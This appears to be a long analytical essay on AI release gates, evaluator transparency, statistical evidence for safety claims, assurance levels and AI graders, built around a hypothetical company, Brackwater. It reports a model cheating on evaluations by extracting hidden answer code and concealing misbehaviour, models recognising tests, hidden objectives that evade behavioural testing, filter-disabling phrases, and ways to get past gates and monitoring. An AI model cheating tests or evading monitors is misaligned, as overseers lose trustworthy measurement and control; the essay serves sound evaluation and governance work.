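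Privacy is a good reason to keep evaluators away from customers' conversations, since the customers have not agreed to share them. Evaluators don't need these conversations to study how a company uses its models internally, but without them it would be hard to measure how often customers misuse a model, unless the company supplied the figures. Excluding legally privileged material could also be a problem, because a company could have its lawyers investigate an incident and then withhold the results.

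Critics worry most about the companies' power to withdraw access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and its partner Redwood Research admitted that fear of deterring companies from inviting evaluators influenced how they drafted their Hugging Face report. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

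Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as a trustworthy verdict. She thinks readers will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can copy safety methods that work, outside scientists can join the debate, and readers can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR acknowledges that its November study did not achieve this kind of transparency.

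Cotra's and McCandlish's arguments conflict most directly over evidence about the pace of research. A detailed account of why Anthropic's research is speeding up could help a competitor speed up too. Publishing the details of how Anthropic's monitors failed would mostly help competitors improve their own, although it could also help an attacker until Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic therefore has a better case for its redactions in the November study than it would have for similar redactions in a report on monitoring.

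McCandlish said the redactions protect commercially sensitive information and avoid helping others build dangerous AI faster, but outsiders can't tell which reason applies to which passage. The first reason could justify withholding far more than the second, since almost any internal fact can be commercially sensitive. Anthropic could label each redaction with its reason. It could also let a government institute read the full report and say publicly whether the redactions were justified. Under the October terms, METR can object to a redaction but can't reveal the withheld passage, so if Anthropic disagrees with the objection, readers have to decide which of them to believe.

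## Admission gates that refuse unless every condition is met

Evidence about an AI model usually has gaps. The company may have redacted part of it, the evaluator may have run out of time, or nobody may have recorded which version was tested. Whoever decides on a release therefore needs a rule for missing evidence as well as for bad results. Under a deny-by-default rule, they refuse the release in either case.

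### The gate step by step

A gate could handle Brackwater's claim about novices and hacking in six steps:

1. Fix the claim and the version. Brackwater states the 5-point limit and submits a digital fingerprint of the model, its filter and its settings. The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the files, and it changes if anything in them changes.
2. List the required evidence. Whoever runs the gate publishes the list before testing starts.
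3. Check the origin, date and scope of each item. A reviewer confirms who produced it and when, and whether it covers this claim and this version.
4. Mark each condition pass, fail or unresolved. A condition is unresolved if the evidence shows neither that it holds nor that it fails.
5. Apply the decision table. The gate admits the model if every condition passes, and otherwise refuses it.
6. Record the decision. The record contains the marks, the reasons for them, the date on which the admission expires and any waiver.

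If m₁ to m₅ are the marks on five conditions, the rule in step 5 is:

admit if and only if m₁ = m₂ = m₃ = m₄ = m₅ = pass

The gate refuses if any condition fails, even if four others pass. It also refuses if a condition is unresolved. The record should keep the two cases apart, because Brackwater has to change something after a failure but may only need to send a missing document to settle an unresolved condition.

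A computer can compare fingerprints and dates, but a person has to judge whether a weakness is "critical". Whoever writes the rules must also decide in advance how strong the evidence must be for a pass, which is a statistical question.

### From computer files to AI models

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight principles for protecting information from unauthorised use or change. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Saltzer and Schroeder credited this principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. *Friday Star Wars* (2005), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reproduces the passage.

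A system that follows this principle keeps everyone out of a file unless a rule lets them in. The alternative is to let everyone in unless a rule keeps them out. The difference matters most when an administrator makes a mistake. If she forgets to give a colleague permission, he will complain that he can't open the file. Under the alternative, she might forget to exclude an intruder, who could then open the file and wouldn't report the mistake.

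A company will complain immediately if a release gate refuses a sound model. If the gate admits a dangerous one, the company has no reason to complain, and everyone else may learn of the mistake only after an attack.

Denying by default does not settle who may write the conditions. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney addressed a similar problem in business computing, where fraud and error are often bigger worries than secrecy. In their model, staff can change important records only through certified procedures, and no one who can certify a procedure is allowed to execute it. A clerk who could do both might write a payment program that sends money to himself, certify it and run it. That October, computer-security groups held a three-day workshop in response to their paper, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in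 Computer Information Systems* describes it as a foundation for defining a model of information integrity.

Clark and Wilson's rule, applied to AI, implies that Brackwater should not both write the gate's conditions and submit models to it. Excluding the testers from the decision isn't enough, because even an impartial reviewer has to admit a model that meets every condition, including any that its maker wrote to suit it.

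### Five conditions and 243 combinations

Suppose the gate for Brackwater's model has five conditions:

| Condition | Pass | Fail | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right version tested | The fingerprint in the test records matches the release | The fingerprints differ | The records don't identify the version |
| Outside results supplied | The evaluator confirms that the file holds all its results | The evaluator says that some are missing | The evaluator hasn't reported |
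| Evidence current | The tests ended within the past 90 days | The tests are older | The records give no date |
| No open critical finding | The reviewer has seen every finding, and no critical one is open | A critical finding is open | Some findings haven't arrived |
| Independent sign-off | Someone with no part in the tests confirms the other marks | She disputes a mark, or took part in the tests | She hasn't finished, or nobody has checked her role |

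Each of the five conditions is marked "pass", "fail" or "unresolved", which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. Deny by default admits only the one in which all five conditions pass. A looser rule, which refuses only on a proven failure, treats "unresolved" like "pass" and admits 2⁵ = 32 combinations, 31 of which have some evidence missing. Both rules refuse the remaining 211, which contain at least one failure.

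Some combinations are more likely than others. Suppose that each condition independently passes in 90% of releases, stays unresolved in 8% and fails in 2%. Deny by default admits 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of releases, and the looser rule admits 0.98⁵ ≈ 90%. About 35% of the releases that the looser rule admits have at least one unresolved condition.

Here are four of the 243 combinations:

| Case | Version | Outside results | Current | No critical finding | Sign-off | Deny by default | Looser rule |
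|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete file | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Admit | Admit |
| Late report | Pass | Unresolved | Pass | Unresolved | Pass | Refuse | Admit |
| Last-minute change | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Refuse | Refuse |
| Known weakness | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Refuse, then waiver | Refuse, then waiver |

With a complete file, Brackwater can release the model until the admission expires.

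The two rules give different results when a report is late. Brackwater wants to launch on Wednesday, but the outside evaluator's report is due on Friday. The report may contain a critical finding, so the condition on critical findings is unresolved too. Deny by default makes Brackwater wait two days for the report, while the looser rule lets it launch without knowing what the evaluator found.

In the third case, Brackwater retrains the model the night before the launch to make it more polite. The fingerprints no longer match, so both rules refuse. The new version may be just as safe, but the testers tested the previous one.

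In the last case, red-teamers have found a phrase that switches off the model's filter. Both rules block admission. Brackwater's chief executive then signs a waiver that lets ten vetted security firms use the model for 30 days while engineers repair the filter. The mark in the record stays "fail", so later readers won't think the filter had been repaired before the waiver.

The looser rule also gives Brackwater a reason not to look for weaknesses. Suppose all the other conditions are met and Brackwater expects a 30% chance that an outside study will find a critical weakness. Under the looser rule, the model has a 70% chance of being admitted if Brackwater commissions the study and is certain to be admitted if it doesn't. Under deny by default, the model is certain to be refused without the study.

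### Four designs for AI

At least four gate designs from 2026 have an explicit rule for missing evidence. One, described in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), is only a proposal. It is a licence to use an AI system for a particular purpose in a particular jurisdiction.

The other three are working software with narrower uses. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that controls which results an AI research agent may keep when it searches for faster programs or new mathematics. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from a business's documents. *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) presents a system that controls which claims may go into a research paper that people write with AI.

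| Design | When it admits | When evidence is missing | Published test of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saparning's licence | All five scores reach their thresholds | Denial or human review | None |
| Guo and colleagues' EPOCH | Every required check passes | The claim stays pending | Six tasks, with and without the gate |
| Zeloni and colleagues' AGO | Every check that counts passes | Human review or "not evaluable" | Simulation of its statistical part |
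| Xia and Wang's ResearchLoop | The required files exist and pass their checks | The claim stays blocked or a draft | 16 tasks, with and without the gate |

Saparning's licence depends on scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A strong score can't make up for a weak one, at least in high-risk uses, but the rules may allow this in low-risk uses by taking a weighted average. The certificate has an expiry date, and the authority can revoke it after an incident. The definition of the risk score still needs work. Saparning defines it as expected harm but approves only high scores, so he presumably means a higher score to indicate less risk.

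EPOCH is closest to the Brackwater gate. Each check returns pass, fail or unresolved, and only a pass counts. A program that exceeds its time limit fails, but if a computer breaks down before a check can run, the result is unresolved. Guo and colleagues tested the full system and a version without the gate on six tasks that involved tuning AI models. On a scale where the worst variant in each task scores 0 and the best scores 100, the full system averaged 77.48 and the version without the gate averaged 40.21.

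The gate therefore seems to have helped EPOCH find better settings. The experiment doesn't show how many false claims the gate stopped, because the score measures only how well the tuned models performed. The scale also exaggerates small differences, since the worst of the five variants gets 0 however close it came to the best.

Zeloni and colleagues tested more directly whether a gate stops bad releases. AGO's statistical part estimates the probability that a new version's pass rate is more than 3 percentage points below the old one's. The researchers simulated new versions whose true pass rates were 5 points lower, using 20 to 200 test cases. A simple rule, which released the new version unless its measured pass rate was more than 3 points lower, let through 29% to 42% of them. AGO's stricter setting let through 22% to 35%, but it also held back 24% to 49% of new versions that were exactly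 as good as the old ones.

This part of AGO doesn't really deny by default, because even on the stricter setting it releases a new version unless the estimated probability that the version is noticeably worse reaches 40%. It blocks a version when results are missing but applies a much looser standard when they are merely weak. An IT consulting firm already uses AGO with clients, though the published tests cover only parts of it.

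In ResearchLoop, a researcher lists the files that a claim needs, and a program checks that they are there. Xia and Wang had an AI model write reports on 16 tasks, three times each. With the full system, about 5% of the model's claims were unsupported, compared with about 13% under ordinary prompting. Removing only the evidence gate raised the unsupported share by 5.4 percentage points.

These results are fairly weak evidence for the gate. If the full system made no difference, a gap like the one with ordinary prompting would still appear by chance about 8% of the time. An earlier experiment with 225 runs found no effect of the gate, and Xia and Wang consider it large enough to have detected one. The script that counted unsupported claims accepted any claim that referred to a real file or figure, even if that source didn't support it.

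### Complete files and false claims

A company can supply every required document for a false claim. In *CANONIC*, Hadley (2026) measured how well one gate handles such claims. CANONIC controls which texts may enter a collection of documents. Its structural gate checks whether the collection defines a claim's terms, whether the claim cites recorded evidence, and whether that evidence falls within a stated period. It does not check whether the evidence supports the claim.

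Hadley ran the gate on 480 artificial texts. Three AI models from different companies labelled each text as sound or unsound, and they agreed closely. The correlation between the gate's decisions and these labels was −0.01, about what a coin toss would score. A gate that admitted exactly the sound texts would score 1. Hadley heads the foundation that promotes CANONIC, so he had little reason to want this result.

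The design of the experiment probably explains much of this result. Hadley balanced the texts, apparently so that well-documented ones were sound no more often than badly documented ones. A gate that looks only at documentation will score about 0 on such a set, however well it checks the documentation. In ordinary life, careful people may document their claims better, which would make complete paperwork mild evidence of truth. The labels also came from AI models that read only the text, so they are an imperfect measure of truth.

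In a smaller experiment, an AI model wrote 62 texts designed to get past the gate, and the gate admitted 98% of them. A gate that checks only whether something is present is easy to cheat. The writer can define a term circularly, record an invented result and then cite it, or choose a time period that suits the claim.

Checking the content helped only in some cases. An AI judge that read the texts scored 0.87 on general subjects but 0.02 on an unfamiliar one. Another gate searched a collection of documents for evidence supporting each claim. It scored 0.41 on the unfamiliar subject but wrongly rejected 72% of the true claims, because no other document in the collection supported them. Hadley also tested the three-model panel on summaries of real papers that journals had retracted for fraud. The panel flagged none, because the fraud was in the data and the writing looked normal.

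A fabricated uplift study could have the right fingerprint, a recent date and an evaluator's name. To catch it, the reviewer would have to get the results directly from the evaluator and compare them with the raw test records.

### How people get round a gate

Waivers are the simplest way around the gate. In the earlier example, the deny-by-default rule refuses 41 of every 100 releases. If Brackwater's chief executive waives 30 of those refusals, 89 releases go ahead, almost as many as under the looser rule.

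Banning waivers might make things worse. No list of conditions fits every case, and staff who can't get a waiver may instead mark a doubtful condition "pass", which leaves no trace. A waiver does less damage if it names the unmet condition, gives a reason, limits who may use the model and expires soon. Company release rules determine who may sign a waiver, but publishing the number of waivers would show outsiders how often refusals are overridden. A gate can also include conditions that no one can waive at that stage. For example, AGO always blocks a version that leaks personal data, even if someone has configured that check to have no effect.

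Someone can also edit the thresholds. Zeloni and colleagues raised AGO's probability threshold for sending a new version to human review from 40% to 50% and reran their simulation on the same test data. The share of worse versions that AGO released rose from 22–35% to 30–44%, which was sometimes no better than the simple rule. AGO stores its thresholds with every decision, so a reviewer can at least find the change afterwards.

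Removing a condition also weakens the gate. If Brackwater drops one of its five conditions, the gate admits 3 of the original 243 combinations, because the dropped condition can have any of the three marks. If it drops two, the gate admits 9.

Evidence can also go out of date without anyone tampering with the gate. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) addresses this problem in software that AI agents help to write. It ties each claim, such as "the tests pass", to a fingerprint of the code the claim covers and all of that code's dependencies. If any of this code changes, the claim lapses until someone repeats the check.

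Tiwari and colleagues compared Assay's method with simpler ones on five public software projects. A fingerprint of only the code named in the claim missed 23% to 68% of the cases in which a claim should have lapsed. A fingerprint of the whole project missed none but made every claim lapse after every change. With Assay's method, 8% to 82% of claims needed a new check, depending on the project.

Brackwater's fingerprint should therefore cover everything that could affect the uplift, including the filter, the company's standing instructions to the model and the tools the model can use. Retraining is harder to handle because nobody can reliably trace which abilities depend on which parts of a model. The cautious choice is to let every claim lapse after retraining, but this requires a lot of repeated testing. An expiry date is useful even when the model stays the same, because attackers learn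 new methods.

A company that writes its own gate may be able to set conditions it can easily meet. ResearchLoop lets the researcher making a claim write the gate for that claim and require either all the listed files or any one of them. Brackwater could write a gate that accepts any one of an uplift study, an automated test or a letter from an expert, then submit the letter. Xia and Wang warn that evidence gates can become paperwork. Their final package passed all 159 checks, some of which concerned the format of the PDF.

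Hadley had a similar problem when he built CANONIC, because he supplied the claims, the evidence and the checks. He calls this "the weakest possible adversary model", and he brought in AI models from other companies for his later experiments.

Assay stops people from reviewing their own claims, and Tiwari and colleagues report that it blocked all nine kinds of cheating they scripted. They acknowledge that a reviewer can still accept weak tests, and that an AI agent with access to the signing key can forge records. Clark and Wilson's rule would help with weak tests if someone other than Brackwater decided which tests were strong enough, but not if that person colluded with the company.

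### What refusal costs

Deny by default will hold back many sound models. In the earlier example, each condition was unresolved in 8% of releases. Suppose checking would show that 90% of these unresolved conditions hold. Deny by default then holds back 31 more releases in every 100 than the looser rule does. About 28 of them meet all five conditions, and about 4 don't (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). On these numbers, deny by default is worthwhile only if wrongly admitting a model does at least 7.6 times as much harm as holding back a sound one.

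That ratio seems easy to reach for a model that might help novices attack a hospital, but it may not be for a chatbot that suggests recipes, where the looser rule could be good enough.

A wrongful refusal often just delays Brackwater, which can supply the missing evidence and apply again. But a delay of a few weeks can be expensive for a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks, and it puts pressure on whoever can sign a waiver.

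Refusing a new version is not always the safe choice, because customers usually keep using the old one. This is harmless in EPOCH, where the old result has already passed every check. But if attackers have found a way around the filter in Brackwater's current model and the new version blocks that method, each day of delay gives them more time to use it.

Brackwater can avoid much of the delay by starting the slowest tests first and giving evaluators access early. Whoever runs the gate can also promise an answer by a set date. A missed deadline must not count as approval, because that would treat every unresolved condition as met.

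For urgent repairs, the gate could use a shorter list of conditions, written in advance. The list might require the right version, a test showing that the repair works, and an independent sign-off. Admission could then expire after 30 days unless the rest of the evidence arrives.

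## What a body of evidence allows a certifier to say

A gate can require every condition to pass, but someone still has to decide how much evidence each condition needs. That depends on how the claim is worded.

Suppose Brackwater recruits 48 novices for each group in its uplift study. Five of those with a search engine break in, compared with six of those with the model. The measured uplift is about 2 percentage points, which is below the limit of 5. But with so few people, a larger true uplift could produce this result by chance, and the usual approximation puts the 95% upper bound at about 13 points. A certifier could sign a statement that the uplift is at most 13 points, but not that it is at most 5. At the same success rates, Brackwater would need about 650 people in each group to support the 5-point claim.

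A certifier can also limit a claim to a period of time. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, it tried to put an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the next six months. It relied partly on extrapolating a trend that had been fairly predictable, which is much more reliable over six months than over six years.

### What 300 clean trials show

Brackwater also wants a certificate for its filter. Testers send 300 requests for help with an attack, and the filter blocks them all. Let p be the chance that the filter fails on any one request. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

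(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a filter has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials the bound is about 1%. A filter that fails on 1% of requests would let through 10,000 in a million, but would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. To support a limit of one failure in a million, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

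The assumptions behind this calculation can fail in practice. The 300 requests may not be independent. If the testers wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, and the filter treats the rewordings alike, they have effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. If Brackwater ran the whole test several times and submitted only the clean run, the bound doesn't hold.

Attackers also look for the requests the filter handles worst, rather than sending typical ones, and they can keep trying. Even at a failure rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

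The product may also differ from what the testers saw, and a fingerprint check can detect this only for the version that Brackwater submits. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing only a company's best-behaved system. Brackwater might have a customised version for one large client with no filter. If thieves copy the model itself, they can also run it without the filter.

The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

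An accurate certificate for Brackwater's filter would therefore be rather clumsy. It would name the version and settings, describe where the requests came from, and state that the failure rate on requests of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence.

### How sure is sure enough

Whoever admits the model needs a threshold as well as a bound. Suppose that admitting a safe model brings a gain of 1, admitting a dangerous one costs 50, and refusing either brings 0. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, admission is worthwhile on average only when

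(1 − q) × 1 − q × 50 > 0, so q < 1/51 ≈ 2%

The 95% bound does not supply q. It describes how often a bad filter would get a perfect score, whereas q is the chance that this filter is bad, which also depends on what the reviewer believed before the test. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the filter either fails on 1% of requests, which counts as dangerous, or never fails. A reviewer who started with a 30% suspicion would conclude after 300 clean trials that

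q = (0.3 × 0.99³⁰⁰) / (0.3 × 0.99³⁰⁰ + 0.7) ≈ 2.06%

This is just above the threshold of 1.96%, so she should refuse. Ten more clean trials would bring q down to 1.87%, and she should admit. A colleague who started at 10% would already be at 0.5%, and one who started at 50% would be at 4.7%. All three have seen the same evidence, so the record should include their starting points.

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes a similar rule for organisations that use AI. They should act only if confidence in the decision exceeds a threshold set in advance, based on the stakes and on which mistake would be worse. In the paper's example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic system and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced the system in a randomised rollout, recorded when doctors overruled it and kept records that outsiders could check. The other let doctors use it as they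 liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend a confident decision to keep using the system. When confidence falls short, the paper suggests waiting, gathering more evidence or adding safeguards.

They don't prescribe any thresholds, and the 50 in the calculation above can't be derived from test results. A developer might put the loss from a wrongful admission at 5 times the gain, which would allow a q of up to 17%. People who live near a hospital that attackers could shut down might put it at 1,000 times, which would lower the limit to 0.1%. Choosing the ratio means judging whose losses count, and a certifier has no special authority to do that. The certifier can state what the evidence shows and leave the ratio to whoever is accountable for the admission, provided that person sets it before seeing the results.

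### When the scoring rule decides the result

People also have to choose how to score a test, and that choice can affect the result more than the model's behavior does. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On its software tasks, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

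| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon of 11.3 hours is about the same as that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shorter than Claude Mythos's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If a gate required a time horizon below 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the standard rule and fail under the other two.

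Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do. It is less cautious for a safety reviewer, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, since finding a bug in a test is not the same as doing a week's work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

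The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can change a score just as much. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for the model with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

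The two scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. At the setting that produced 99.9%, it scored 54.8% with the standard harness. The harness therefore accounts for the whole gap.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, then 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize therefore originally barred custom harnesses from its official ranking and gave every model the same instructions.

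OpenAI objected in July. Its researchers reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model could keep its reasoning and summarise its history, as it does in OpenAI's own products. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowing general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them.

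ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels each, but many outlets still compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made the same comparison, and gives the fair one as 62.7% against 7.8%.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure safety, but testers of dangerous abilities face the same choice. To compare companies' models, it is sensible to use the same plain harness for all of them. To learn what an attacker could do with Brackwater's model, testers should turn on every feature an attacker could turn on.

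The rule should follow from the claim, so whoever sets the standard for the claim should also choose the rule before testing starts. Developers know their models' settings best, so they should have a say, but not the final decision. ARC Prize comes fairly close to this arrangement. It takes donations from AI companies, but it publishes its testing policy, has outside academics review its methods, and excludes staff with an interest in a company from decisions about that company's results. A published policy also lets outsiders notice exceptions. For example, ARC Prize caps each run at $10,000, but its Astra runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000, and it doesn't explain why in its policy or its post on the results.

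Some problems become visible only during the test, as the amount of cheating did for METR. The certifier should then keep the result under the planned rule, publish the results under alternative rules beside it, and mark the condition unresolved if reasonable rules lead to different verdicts.

### Four levels of assurance

Even a well-chosen rule is of little use if the company has misled the people applying it. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an auditor still has to trust what the company says.

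| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyber-attack | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
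| 2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release gate | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
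| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The conclusion at level 1 describes the auditor's search more than the system. In a headline, "we found no evidence of danger" easily becomes "there is no danger", which three weeks of outside access can't establish. A level 2 auditor can also check that the tested model is the one customers get, and can catch a company that reported only its favourable results.

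In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They intend level 4 for very demanding uses, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

A higher level makes the evidence more trustworthy but does not increase the amount of it. An auditor with complete access to Brackwater who sees 300 clean trials can still claim only that the failure rate is below 1%. The levels do help when evidence is missing, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason.

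### What behaviour cannot show

Some claims may be impossible to verify with any number of ordinary tests. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue this about claims that a model has no hidden objectives or would not deceive its overseers. Tests and red-teaming record what a model does. A model that hides an objective throughout the tests produces the same record as a model that has none, so a certifier can't tell from the record which kind of model was tested.

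Behavioural tests can establish some claims. One successful attack proves that a model can attack, and tests can also establish limits on bias or on errors under specified conditions. Brackwater's 5-point claim falls between the claims that such tests can establish and those they can't, because the uplift study tests it directly only if the model isn't holding back.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that Brackwater's model has a hidden objective. If such a model would reveal its objective in 1% of trials, then by the same arithmetic as in the filter example, 300 clean trials reduce her suspicion to about 2%. If it would recognise and pass every test, clean trials are equally likely whether or not the model has a hidden objective, so her suspicion stays at 30% no matter how many trials it passes. "Cannot verify" is therefore strictly true only if concealment is perfect. If concealment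 is imperfect, tests are evidence, but their strength is unknown because nobody knows how often a deceptive model would reveal its objective.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but did so fairly openly. METR found this openness somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more about a future model with a cleaner record, because that model may have learned to evade detection.

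Seth and Sankarapu are less convincing about what governments demand. They assessed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and concluded that all of them call for at least one thing an outside verifier can't check. But they checked only four of the 21 against the original texts, and they concede that many were designed to require documented procedures. A law that requires a company to publish its risk assessment doesn't require it to prove that its model has no secret aims. The criticism applies better to readers who treat the published assessment as proof.

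Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of a concept, such as deception, in the model's internal activity. Activation patching replaces part of that activity to see whether the behaviour changes. A third method compares the model before and after safety training. They would require a company's results from all three methods to agree, an outside verifier to reproduce them on secure hardware, and the outcome to be published even if it is a failure.

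Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if 100 answers in 100,000 are deceptive, such a probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 9% of the answers it flagged would be deceptive. A company could also train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it may replace one kind of weak assurance with another. They also think the full set of methods can't yet be applied to the largest models.

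The proposal is also limited to claims that a verifier can check on a set of test cases, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons". A verifier can't check "the model has no hidden objectives" this way, so the pilot would not certify the kind of statement that motivated it. It could still provide useful evidence about narrower claims.

The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is to ask certifiers whether the company's controls would still work if the model's aims were bad, an approach researchers call AI control, instead of asking for claims about the aims themselves. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this can't replace evidence about the model where a law requires it. That is fair, but a certifier who can't establish a claim should decline to certify it whatever the law says, and Seth and Sankarapu also think governments should narrow their demands if the new methods fail.

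Brackwater could instruct a copy of its model to try 300 times, in different ways, to smuggle a file past the company's monitoring system. If the system caught every attempt, a certifier could state that it misses fewer than 1% of similar attempts by an equally capable model. She would need to know that the copy was really trying and was as capable as the model Brackwater uses, but she wouldn't need to know the model's goals. If one successful theft would be a disaster, a 1% miss rate may be far too high.

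## When AI systems run the tests and grade them

Nobody at Brackwater will want to write 300 smuggling attempts and read every log by hand. The company will probably give the work to AI agents, which can finish it overnight.

An agent that designs the test can include only the tricks it thinks of. One that runs the test has to decide what to do when an attempt crashes, and it may be able to change the logs. One that grades the attempts has to decide whether an alarm that sounded after the file had left counts as a catch. If an agent also writes the report, it may not mention that 40 of the 300 attempts crashed before they began. Excluding those 40 would raise the upper bound on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.2%.

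People also get some of these choices wrong, but several people would normally share the work, and one may notice another's mistake. If copies of one model do everything, a misunderstanding at the start can pass through every stage. Britain's AI Security Institute gives its AI graders rubrics written by experts, which keeps part of the judgement outside the model.

### Why a copy makes a poor second reviewer

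Suppose a reviewer misses a serious flaw in 20% of the reports that contain one. The chance that a colleague misses it too is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

If a model and a colleague each miss 20% of the flaws in a set of reports, and their mistakes are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the flaws get past both reviews. A copy of the same model has the same training, so it will tend to fail on the same reports. If the copy misses 90% of the flaws that the original missed, 18% get past both, and the extra review has achieved very little.

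Models may also favour writing that resembles their own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Judges Matters* for four families of freely downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared the answers of every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded answers it had written itself.

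Qwen's judge preferred Qwen's answers to the others by 16 percentage points, but just over half of that gap arose because Qwen's answers were better. To separate favouritism from quality, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same answers. Counting a tie as half a win, Gemma's answers won 54.3% of their comparisons when Gemma's judge graded them and 45.9% when the other three judges did, a difference of 8.4 points. The difference was 7.6 points each for Yi and Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. The average was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

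Controlling for which answers human readers preferred did not shrink the effect. Much of it seems to come from familiarity. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word for word, and controlling for this predictability reduced the effect by 61%, although the researchers don't claim to have shown that familiarity is the cause.

If familiarity is the cause, hiding the author's name won't help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even with the authors' names hidden. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did.

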